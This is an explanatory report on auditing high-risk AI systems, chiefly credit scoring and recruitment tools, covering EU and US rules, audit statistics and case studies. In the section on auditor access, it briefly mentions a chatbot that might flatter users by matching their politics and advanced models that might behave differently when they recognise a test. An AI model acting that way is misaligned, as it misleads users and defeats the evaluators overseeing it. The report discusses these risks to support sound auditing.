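Suppose a bank wants to buy a system that reads applicants' incomes from their bank statements and then calculates their credit scores. Because the AI Act lets the provider assess this system without a third party, the bank requires an outside audit in the purchase contract and hires an auditor.

The Act doesn't prescribe a procedure for such an audit, but researchers have published several. Three of them are useful at different points:

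- Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, describe how a company's own auditors can examine a product before launch. They add a method for ranking risks and a final stage at which the company may abandon the product.
- Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022), in *capAI*, list 40 items to check and name the person who should answer for each one. They wrote it for the proposed AI Act, so its legal details, such as the fines, are out of date.
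- Buscemi and colleagues, in their framework of December 2025, break the Act's requirements into 66 checks and sort them by what each one examines.

### Scope, criteria and the evidence request

The auditor and the bank first agree on which version, components and applicants the audit covers. At this stage, Raji and colleagues have the auditors study the system's purpose, look for similar products elsewhere and ask whom it could harm, but do very little with the system itself. The auditors also bring in independent experts and people from marginalised groups, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. For example, a debt adviser might point out that self-employed people are paid at irregular intervals, which could cause errors in software designed for monthly salaries.

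The parties then set the criteria. In this example, the system may misread at most 1 percent of bank statements, where a misreading is an error of more than 5 percent in the applicant's income. The limit applies separately to salaried and self-employed applicants. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to equal the results for different groups must be, but they don't give a number. The parties should agree on one before anyone sees the results, so that the provider can't choose a limit to suit the results.

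Next, the auditor asks the provider for the technical documentation, the test data, access to the version on sale and the names of staff to interview. *capAI* is a useful template for this request. For example, it makes a data scientist responsible for describing how the model performs on extreme values and on protected attributes (characteristics, such as sex, on which the law prohibits discrimination).

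An outside auditor should ask for more than the template does, because many items require only a "short description". The project manager answers 15 of the 40 items, including what the performance criteria are and, later, whether the model meets them, so someone else should check that the criteria were sensible.

### Documents and interviews

Raji and colleagues have auditors check that all the expected documents exist before testing begins. If any are missing, the auditors may write them or tell the product team to do so. This is practical inside a company, but auditors who write the description of the training data then judge their own work. An outside auditor should leave the writing to the provider and record the missing documents as a finding.

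Auditors can also use the documents to decide what to test. One of the paper's invented cases is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The data sheet for its training photographs shows that almost 78 percent of the people in them were 45 or younger, so an auditor who has read it knows to try the booth on older faces.

Interviews can uncover problems that no document records, because decisions that each look reasonable can cause a problem together. Suppose an engineer at the provider says the team deleted bank statements with more than 20 incoming payments a month because these statements slowed down training. A colleague mentions that the test data came from the same cleaned collection. Neither sees a problem, but together their answers show that nobody has tested the system on the busiest accounts of self-employed people.

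The auditor adds this to a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The auditor runs the tests for the most serious entries first.

### From legal text to test to evidence

Buscemi and colleagues distinguish controls from tests. A control is a procedure or safeguard, such as a rule about who may see the data, while a test measures how the system behaves. They also label each check by whether it targets the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product. The table follows one requirement through their framework. The last three rows are an invented example because the framework has no pass marks.

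| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Legal text | Article 15: an appropriate level of accuracy |
| Narrower requirement | Accuracy and uncertainty |
| Check | Calibration: does the model's stated confidence match its performance? |
| Type and target | A test of the model |
| Test | Take 2,000 past borrowers to whom the model gives a 5 percent chance of default, and count the defaults |
| Pass mark | Between 4 and 6 percent defaulted |
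| Evidence | A signed report with the model version, data set and date: 168 borrowers, or 8.4 percent, defaulted, so the model fails |

Buscemi and colleagues applied the framework to a system that the Swedish truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on vehicles. The resulting entries vary in quality as evidence. The entry on resistance to attack records that the team tested the system with artificial attacks. The entry on calibration lists confidence intervals among the performance measures, but these show how precisely performance was measured, not whether the model's own confidence is justified. Other entries are instructions, such as to provide a data sheet, so an auditor would have to find out whether anyone had followed them.

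Only 13 of the 66 checks are tests; the other 53 are controls, and a provider could satisfy most of those without running the system. Power's objection that audits come to examine the paperwork instead of the work therefore applies here, unless the auditor gives each test more weight than each control.

### What does passing a test prove?

Suppose the auditor checks 300 bank statements and finds no misreadings. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, and the *n* cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

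*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

For 300 cases the bound is about 1 percent. A system with a higher failure rate would pass this test less than one time in 20. That is good evidence, but a 1 percent failure rate would still mean 1,000 misread incomes in a year with 100,000 applications.

The bound is weaker for any smaller group within the sample. If 100 of the 300 statements belong to self-employed people, the auditor can only say that the failure rate for them is probably below 3 percent. If one applicant in ten is self-employed, a random sample of 300 will contain about 30 of their statements, and the bound rises to about 10 percent. A system that misread 4 percent of their statements, four times the limit, would still have a 29 percent chance of reading all 30 correctly.

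The audit plan should therefore state the sample size for each group. A random sample would need about 3,000 statements to include 300 self-employed applicants, so it is cheaper to collect 300 from each group separately. The provider may need weeks to obtain them, and an auditor who notices a shortage in the last week has to accept a weaker result or delay the release.

In this example, the auditor planned to check salaried and self-employed applicants separately, with 300 statements from each group. The system misread none of the salaried applicants' statements but 12 of the self-employed applicants', or 4 percent. An auditor who had checked only the overall error rate, 0.4 percent in the bank's real mix of applicants, would have passed the system.

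Several other things affect what a result is worth:

- If the 300 statements come from only 30 people, the cases aren't independent, and in the worst case the bound is about 10 percent instead of 1 percent.
- A single failure in 300 cases raises the bound to about 1.6 percent. A system with a true rate of 0.5 percent, well within the limit, would have at least one failure in 78 percent of such tests. An auditor who doesn't want to reject good systems needs a larger sample that allows for a few failures.
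- If an auditor checks ten groups and the system is just over the limit in all of them, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one passes by luck.
- Comparing two groups takes more data. If the system wrongly refuses about 10 percent of both women and men, samples of 100 each leave a margin of error of about eight percentage points, too wide to check a limit of five. About 1,100 people in each group would reduce it to 2.5 points.

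The result also applies only to statements like those in the sample. If they all came from three large banks, the test provides little evidence about customers of a fourth bank.

### Grading, correction and the decision

Raji and colleagues grade each risk as high, mid or low by combining its likelihood with its severity. They estimate likelihood from the tests and severity from the earlier interviews and the study of social effects.

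| Finding | Grade | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The system misreads 4 percent of self-employed applicants' statements | High: it happens often and can cost someone a loan | Repair the reader and test it on new statements |
| The model underestimates the risk of default | High: people may get loans they can't repay | Recalibrate the model and repeat the test on other borrowers |
| One test report lacks a signature | Low: the raw results confirm the figures | Have the responsible engineer check and sign it |

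In this framework, the auditors and engineers plan the corrections together. An outside auditor should be more careful, since anyone who helps design a repair has a reason to find that it works. The auditor also needs new statements for the second test, because the engineers have seen the old ones and could fix those 12 errors without fixing the cause.

An audit is more useful if readers can see what the company changed in response. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic and expected the company to revise it. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. If it had published only the updated review, outsiders would not have known what the original review had led Anthropic to correct.

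The company's leadership then decides what to do with the product, and Raji and colleagues use two invented cases to show how much this depends on the product's use. The owners of the photo booth can train the model on more varied faces and release it. The other product is a tool that screens families for child abuse, where a false alarm may separate a family and a missed case may leave a child in danger. Raji and colleagues think the company might have to suspend or cancel that project.

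As a middle option, the bank could use the system for salaried applicants only and have loan officers read the other statements until the repaired version passes. This still requires the recalibration to succeed, since that fault affects everyone. The auditor cannot impose any of this, so the contract should allow the bank to withhold payment while a high-grade finding remains open.

### What can auditors learn from each kind of access?

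An auditor with access only to outputs can run the bank-statement test and check how the score changes with different inputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this isn't enough. Nobody can try every possible input, so rare failures may go unnoticed. The auditor also can't examine the components separately, and a developer who knows the test cases can change the system's answers to them without correcting the underlying flaw.

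An auditor with access to the model's internals can search for failures more efficiently by calculating which small changes to an input would affect the output most. This access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. An auditor who sees only the outputs can only collect answers that look impartial. If another program could not detect from the chatbot's internal computations whether a user had revealed conservative or liberal views, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot does not adapt to those views.

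Documents and staff help the auditor choose tests and trace a failure to its source. The engineer's remark about deleted statements did both.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends testing a system through its outputs because such tests are easy to repeat, work for any type of model and provide concrete evidence about the particular system. But the paper calls access to outputs the minimum for an informative audit, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than the titles suggest. How much more an auditor needs depends on the system. The internals of a scorecard with 20 inputs are a formula anyone can read, and most of the advanced methods in Casper and colleagues' review are for neural networks. The auditor needs the documents for both kinds of system.

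Providers often object that auditors could leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries have solved similar problems. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. For AI, the auditor can analyse the model through an interface that prevents copying, or work in a secure room at the provider's office under a confidentiality agreement.

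Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, takes the argument further for the most advanced models in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It says that outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before release, when the developer may already have been using the model internally for a long time. Testing that version also reveals little about the company's monitoring, and the model may behave differently if it recognises a test. This last problem doesn't arise with an ordinary credit-scoring formula but could with a recruitment tool built on a language model.

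### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two leading AI developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators study general-purpose models, but a bank's auditor has to negotiate over the same kind of access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six people and describes their working conditions. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give details of two of these projects.

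| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Limited to an agreed scope, in a secure on-site environment |
| Size | Six people | Apollo Research: six people for four months; Transluce: a six-week pilot |
| Publication | METR publishes its results; Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions | The assessors publish; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
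| Openness about limits | METR may say whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether its findings depend on it | Apollo Research may explain the conditions and limitations of its work |

Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators. OpenAI's terms are narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts Altman's pledge of "employee level" access with a pilot that appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot doesn't fulfil the pledge.

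Readers may be unable to check an audit's findings even when the auditor had good access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR used its right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

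The bank could copy this right into its contract and improve on it by letting the provider remove trade secrets from the public version of the report, while the bank and its supervisor receive the full text.

### Who pays, and who answers for a bad audit?

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally, but it pays one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, even if the company never asks it to be.

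In the example, the bank pays for the audit. This is better than having the provider pay, because a bad system would harm the bank. But the bank may want to launch on time, and rejected applicants have no say in which auditor it hires. Whoever pays may also influence the scope. A provider that keeps the statement reader out of the audit doesn't need to influence the findings, so the audit report should state what the auditor asked to examine and was refused.

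Financial auditing offers some remedies. Casper and colleagues point to the United States, where the Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets rules on auditors' independence and a public board makes registered auditors follow common standards. Accreditation could work similarly for AI auditors, and *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) recommended considering it. Accredited certifiers already exist for management systems, but auditors who test models would need to prove different skills. The accreditation body would also need the power to remove auditors who do poor work.

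Auditors would have another reason to be careful if a bank or a rejected applicant could claim damages for a negligent audit. This liability might also lead them to write narrower opinions and charge more. Accreditation would probably have to come first, since a court can hardly call an audit negligent until the profession has agreed on what a competent one involves.

### Practice and cost

The evidence on what auditors do is thin and getting old. Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 189 organisations whose work involved or was directly relevant to algorithmic audits. They surveyed 152 people in the field and interviewed ten industry leaders, and found audit practice poorly defined. Casper and colleagues reported in January 2024 that there were still no widely adopted norms, and that developers mostly evaluated unreleased or proprietary systems themselves and chose which results to disclose.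 The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are a clear advance on that, but they cover only a few developers of general-purpose models, so they provide little evidence about audits of other businesses, such as a company that sells credit scores.

The main official cost estimates come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the proposed AI Act. For an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Verification would thus cost about 2 to 4 percent of the system's value. At an assumed daily rate of €1,000, that pays for three to seven and a half days of an auditor's time, which might cover a document review and a few interviews but would not also cover collecting and checking 600 bank statements.

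A provider without a quality management system would pay far more. A study for the Commission by Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it €71,400 a year. A company can spread that cost over all its products, and a bank may already have most of the necessary procedures. These figures are forecasts based on the 2021 proposal, so a small provider with one product should get its own quotes and ask what sample sizes they include.

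## What have checks and audits of credit scoring shown?

Credit has the longest record of pre-use model checks of any high-risk use, because banks were checking statistical models long before the AI Act. They could compare a model's predictions with whether borrowers repaid, and they had a reason to do so, since a bank loses money when a model approves people who then default. A bank loses much less when a model refuses people who would have repaid, and it normally never finds out. Checks that banks designed to protect themselves can therefore miss the errors that hurt applicants.

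### Model validation at US banks

The best-known rules for these checks came from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, issued by the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks. The two agencies asked banks to put their models through "effective challenge", in which informed, objective people look for a model's weaknesses and have enough influence to get them corrected. Validators were generally not to be responsible for building or using the model, or to have a stake in whether it passed. Developers could do part of the validation if an independent party reviewed it critically. Internal control under the AI Act has no such independence rule.

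Validation under SR 11-7 had three elements:

- To evaluate conceptual soundness, validators study the model's design and the evidence for it. They ask whether the data resemble the bank's own customers, compare the model with alternatives, and check whether small changes in the inputs cause unexpectedly large changes in the score.
- Ongoing monitoring starts when the model goes into use. It includes comparing the model with others, such as a credit bureau's, and tracking how often loan officers override it. If their overrides consistently improve on the model's results, the model probably needs revision.
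- Outcomes analysis compares the model's forecasts with what happened.

Validators can do one form of outcomes analysis, back-testing, before a model's release by using old loans. Suppose developers fitted a model to loans made between 2019 and 2021 to predict defaults within 24 months. Validators can apply it to 5,000 loans made in 2022 and count how many defaulted within that period. Suppose the model predicted that 4 percent would default, but 6 percent did. If the borrowers default independently of one another, chance would rarely move the rate by more than about half a percentage point, so the bank has to look for another cause, such as a missing variable or a change in the economy.

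If validation found significant faults, the bank was not supposed to use the model until it had fixed them, except under very tight constraints. The same rules covered models bought from vendors. A bank that lacked the data to finish validation before first use had to document this, tell the model's users and add other safeguards.

### The guidance that replaced SR 11-7

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the same text.

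| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of model risk | Adverse consequences of decisions based on wrong or misused outputs | Adverse financial consequences |
| Independence of validators | Generally no responsibility for developing or using the model | Enough to stay objective; the rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
| Validation before first use | Expected, with exceptions such as a lack of data | Generally expected, with exceptions such as an urgent business need |
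| Later reviews | At least once a year | As often as the model requires |
| Main scope | All supervised banks, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |

SR 11-7 was guidance too, but it set out what supervisors expected. Under SR 26-2, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or unsafe practices.

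SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast. It covers a bank's ordinary scoring formula but not a language model that reads applicants' bank statements, so the bank has to decide for itself how to control that model. In the bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI. The bulletin also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

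The agencies wanted to match the effort to the risk, which is reasonable for a small bank with a few simple models. The core of validation remains, but banks are under less pressure to do it properly. An auditor can still take criteria from the 2011 text if the bank agrees to this in the contract.

The new definition of model risk matters more for applicants. Under this definition, wrongful refusals that cost a large bank little hardly count as model risk, so validators who follow it closely have little reason to look for them. Separate laws against discrimination may still require the bank to look for them.

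### Banking rules under the AI Act

European banks also had to follow rules on models before the AI Act. A bank needs its supervisor's permission before using its own credit-risk models to calculate how much capital it must hold. In guidelines issued in 2020, the European Banking Authority (EBA) asked banks to make the inputs and outputs of the models they use to grant loans traceable and auditable.

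The AI Act lets banks build on this work. In addition to its rules on quality management and logs, it allows a bank to keep the technical documentation with its other financial records. A bank that deploys a scoring system can meet its duty to monitor the system by following the internal governance rules in financial law. A bank that provides a scoring system can combine the Act's risk management with its existing procedures, but it must still complete the conformity assessment and meet the requirements on data, human oversight and accuracy.

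In November 2025 the EBA published a comparison of the Act with EU banking and payments law, focusing on creditworthiness assessment. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, although it expected that banks would have to make some effort to combine the two sets of rules. Compatible rules can still have different purposes. Capital rules are about whether a bank can survive its losses, and a model can forecast total losses well while overestimating the risk of a small group of applicants, because that group has little effect on the total.

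Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that banks were pleased to have more time before the high-risk rules apply. They can use some of it to test for bias. The Omnibus extended the permission to process sensitive data for this purpose to deployers, so a bank that buys its scores can also process such data where strictly necessary. The European Parliament and Council made the permission available before the rules apply so that providers could prepare for them.

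### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

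The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees Regulation B, issued two circulars on how the duty to give specific reasons applies to AI. In 2022 it wrote that lenders must give these reasons even if their model is too complex to explain. In 2023 it added that they cannot pick the nearest reason from a standard form if it doesn't reflect the real one. For example, "purchasing history" may be too vague if the model reacted to particular purchases. The circulars only interpret the law. The duty itself is in Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on how an administration regards the circulars.

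A lender needs a method for turning scores into reasons before it refuses its first applicant. An auditor can test this method in advance by running a few hundred invented applications, then changing the inputs named in the refusal notices to check the reasons given.

### What the EU's Court of Justice requires

EU law approaches explanations through data protection, and two cases about credit checks have settled much of what it requires.

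SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. After a lender used such a score to refuse a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions and it only supplied information.

In December 2023 the Court ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could not get a proper explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe them one and the lender would not know how the score was calculated. The GDPR allows such automated decisions only with safeguards and on limited grounds, such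 as explicit consent or necessity for a contract.

The Court gave no percentage for "strongly", so an auditor has to look at how lenders use the score. The auditor can check the lender's credit policy before release to see whether loan officers may approve anyone below the cut-off, and check the log afterwards to see whether they do. If officers reversed two of 4,000 refusals, it would be hard to argue that they made the decisions.

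The second case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, because an ordinary person could not understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, as counterfactual explanations do.

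The Court also ruled that a company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's in each case. National law can't generally deny access whenever trade secrets are at stake, as an Austrian provision did.

A check before deployment could have exposed the problem in both cases. An auditor would request an explanation of an invented applicant's score, ask someone outside the company to read it and say what they would change to get a better score, and then test those changes on the model.

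In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR, in a package separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which left the GDPR alone. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, and could more easily refuse requests for access that it considers abusive. The proposal would make automated credit refusals easier to justify but keep the right to information about their logic. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets borrowers ask for an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically.

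### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders described a similar difference between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, raised both women's limits within days. The New York State Department of Financial Services then investigated whether the bank had discriminated against women, and published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

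The investigators read several thousand pages of records, interviewed applicants who had complained and met both companies. They also obtained data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch in August 2019 until the first complaints. Using regression, a statistical method that can compare people who are alike in other respects, they found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. The bank could explain its decision in every complaint sent to the regulator, citing factors such as income, debt and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for example because only one was named on the mortgage.

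The regulator found no unlawful discrimination, intentional or otherwise. This finding is strong evidence against the simplest version of the accusation, that the bank treated women worse than men with the same finances, but it doesn't establish that women and men were approved at the same rate. The published account omits the approval rates, the list of control variables and the margins of error, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

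An invented example shows why the choice of comparison matters. A lender approves 80 percent of people with a long credit history and 40 percent of those with a short one, regardless of sex:

| | Long history | Short history | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 400 of 500 approved | 200 of 500 approved | 60 percent |
| Men | 600 of 750 approved | 100 of 250 approved | 70 percent |

A regression that controls for credit history finds no difference between women and men, but women are still approved less often. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on whether the lender needs to give credit history so much weight, which the regression doesn't test. The New York regulator noted that lawful credit scores can perpetuate past discrimination, and called for stronger and more modern laws on credit scoring.

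The investigation did find faults in transparency and customer service. Federal law required the bank to explain refusals, but not the limits it gave to people it accepted. Staff couldn't tell customers why their limits were low, and customers had to wait six months before they could appeal. The regulator thought the bank seemed unprepared for surprising results and noted that it had been under pressure to meet a launch date.

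A trial run before launch would probably have found these faults. The bank could have run applications from 20 invented married couples who shared bank accounts but had different credit histories, then asked customer service staff to explain each difference in the results. It could also have reviewed its appeals policy. Testing the model alone would not have been enough, because the bank could explain its decisions to the regulator but not to its customers.

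Goldman Sachs also ran a small experiment with applicants who had little or no credit history. It offered to consider their past purchases of Apple devices and gave those it approved a limit of at most $2,500, which kept the cost of the experiment low. The bank ended the programme after concluding that the data did not make its decisions more accurate, which is the kind of problem outcomes analysis is meant to detect.

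### The monitor at Upstart

Upstart runs an online platform that uses machine learning to assess applicants for loans from its partner banks. Its model considers applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that this disadvantaged people from historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the claim. That December the company, the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

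Before the tests began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' entrance exam scores and used graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted for the lower average incomes of graduates from colleges where at least 80 percent of students belong to one racial group. Suppose those graduates earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. The model would then treat a college in the first group whose graduates earn $44,000 like a college in the second group whose graduates earn $55,000, because both are 10 percent above their group's average. The monitor's results therefore apply to the revised model and don't show whether the original criticism was right.

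The monitor first tested whether any input was a close proxy for race, sex, national origin or age, meaning that it helped the model predict repayment solely or largely because of its link to one of those traits. It found no evidence that any was. Some inputs could predict whether an applicant was 62 or older, but that didn't appear to be the main reason they helped predict repayment. The monitor tested inputs one at a time, so it could have missed a proxy that the model created by combining several.

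The monitor then compared approval rates for different groups, using estimates of applicants' race. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third of four reports, defines the main measure, the adverse impact ratio:

*ratio = approval rate of the protected group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group*

A ratio below 0.90 counted as practically significant if chance was an unlikely explanation. In the example above, the ratio for women is 60 ÷ 70, or 0.86. The New York regulator compared applicants with equivalent credit characteristics. The monitor deliberately did not control for creditworthiness at this stage, because even a legitimate criterion might be replaceable with one that excludes fewer people.

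Black applicants were the only group with a ratio below 0.90 compared with white applicants. This was true in data from early 2021, late 2021 and early 2022. Some groups also paid somewhat higher interest rates, but the differences were below the monitor's threshold. These gaps don't prove unlawful discrimination, and the monitor wrote that it often finds at least one such gap in other companies' credit models. Upstart called the disparity "an industry-wide challenge" rooted in racial inequities, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether another model could do the same job with a smaller gap, which the monitor asked next.

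The monitor searched for an alternative to Upstart's model by varying the model's settings and combinations of inputs. The alternative had to perform adequately without creating or worsening significant gaps for other groups. The monitor found a model that would probably have qualified, but Upstart had already replaced the version under examination, and the monitor had not checked whether the alternative would predict less accurately for some groups. It therefore recommended that Upstart apply the search method to later versions instead of adopting that model.

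A check before release could have found the gap in approvals, because a company can run a new model on past applications without lending any money. The evidence would be a report on approval rates by group and a list of the alternatives the developers tried, with their reasons for rejecting each one. Upstart now tests for disparities before every update.

### When is a fairer model accurate enough?

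Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but the company and the monitor could not agree on how much accuracy an alternative model should be allowed to lose (Relman Colfax, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, final report, 2024).

Suppose the current model scores 82 on some measure of accuracy, with a likely range of 80.5 to 83.5. An alternative that approves more Black applicants scores 81.2. The monitor would presume that the alternative meets Upstart's business needs because its score is within the current model's likely range.

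Upstart would compare the two models directly. If both have assessed the same borrowers, an unusually bad year for defaults affects both, so the difference between their scores can be much more certain than either score. The difference here might be 0.8 points, with a range of 0.6 to 1. On this evidence the alternative is less accurate, and Upstart would reject it.

Upstart's method is better for establishing whether one model is less accurate than the other. The monitor replied that a real difference can still be too small to matter to the business. It pointed to a potential alternative that was practically indistinguishable from the current model at predicting default, although Upstart's model also has to predict early repayment. The expected business effects were mixed, with direct gains for Upstart but possible harm to the lenders and investors who fund the loans. Upstart argued that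 it depends on those investors more than an ordinary bank does and that they are very sensitive to accuracy.

However, the width of the current model's range is an awkward basis for deciding how much accuracy a company should give up for a fairer model. If the range reflects the amount of test data, a company with little data would have to accept a larger loss than one with a lot. The monitor describes another practice that avoids this problem: some lenders already tolerate a certain decline in accuracy, say 5 percent, before they rebuild a model, and they apply the same limit to fairer alternatives. Such a lender can hardly reject a model that would benefit Black applicants because it is 2 percent less accurate. As with any pass mark, the parties should set the limit before they see the results.

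The monitor warned that if an alternative must match the current model's performance exactly, companies will rarely adopt one, and the search becomes "window-dressing". Developers have usually tuned the current model to score as well as possible on the chosen measure, so almost any alternative will score slightly lower. Upstart said its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart.

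Federal pressure to resolve the question has since weakened. The monitor's argument depends on disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group and a less harmful alternative would meet the same need. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and that November the CFPB proposed to remove the doctrine from Regulation B. The calculations are still just as useful to an auditor whose criteria come from a contract or another country's law.

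Few companies have let an outsider publish as much about a working credit model as Upstart did. The safeguards for its confidential data made the tests much slower than an internal review would have been. The audit did not cover marketing. If a lender's advertisements never reach people it expects to refuse, approval rates among applicants can look equal even though the lender has excluded one group almost entirely.

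### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts Attorney General. The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. One model used the average default rate of borrowers from each applicant's college, which allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A separate rule automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

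An auditor could have found both practices before any applicant was refused. The list of inputs would have shown the college default rate, and a test on past applications would have measured its effect on approvals. The risk was public by February 2020, when a group of senators wrote to Upstart and other lenders that federal and New York authorities had found judging borrowers by their college could break the law in some circumstances.

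The immigration rule would have been even easier to find, but only if the auditor looked beyond the model. SR 26-2 excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so a bank could validate its scoring model thoroughly and never examine a rule that rejects people before they get a score. The auditor should ask for every rule applied between the application form and the final decision, then submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in immigration status.

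## What have audits of recruitment software shown?

Employers find it harder than lenders to learn whether their decisions were right, because a bank has repayment records but an employer often has only a manager's opinion of the people it hired. Auditors of recruitment software have therefore concentrated on whether the software selects some groups less often than others, which they can measure from applicants' records.

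### The impact ratio

Auditors usually calculate an impact ratio, which is like the ratio that Upstart's monitor used except that each group's selection rate is divided by that of the most selected group. Suppose a CV-screening tool advances 40 of 200 women and 90 of 300 men to an interview. The selection rates are 20 and 30 percent, so the ratio for women is 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted as a guideline in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of adverse impact. The ratio alone doesn't establish whether the tool discriminates unlawfully.

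The auditor also has to check whether chance could explain the gap. A standard test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error:

*z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the selection rates for men and women, *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of male and female applicants, and *p* is the overall selection rate, which is 130 of 500, or 26 percent.

| Women advanced | Men advanced | Impact ratio | *z* | Chance of a gap this large if the tool treats both groups alike |
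|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 200 | 90 of 300 | 0.67 | 2.5 | About 1 percent |
| 4 of 20 | 9 of 30 | 0.67 | 0.8 | More than 40 percent |

The second employer can't conclude that its tool is fair. It simply has too few applicants to tell.

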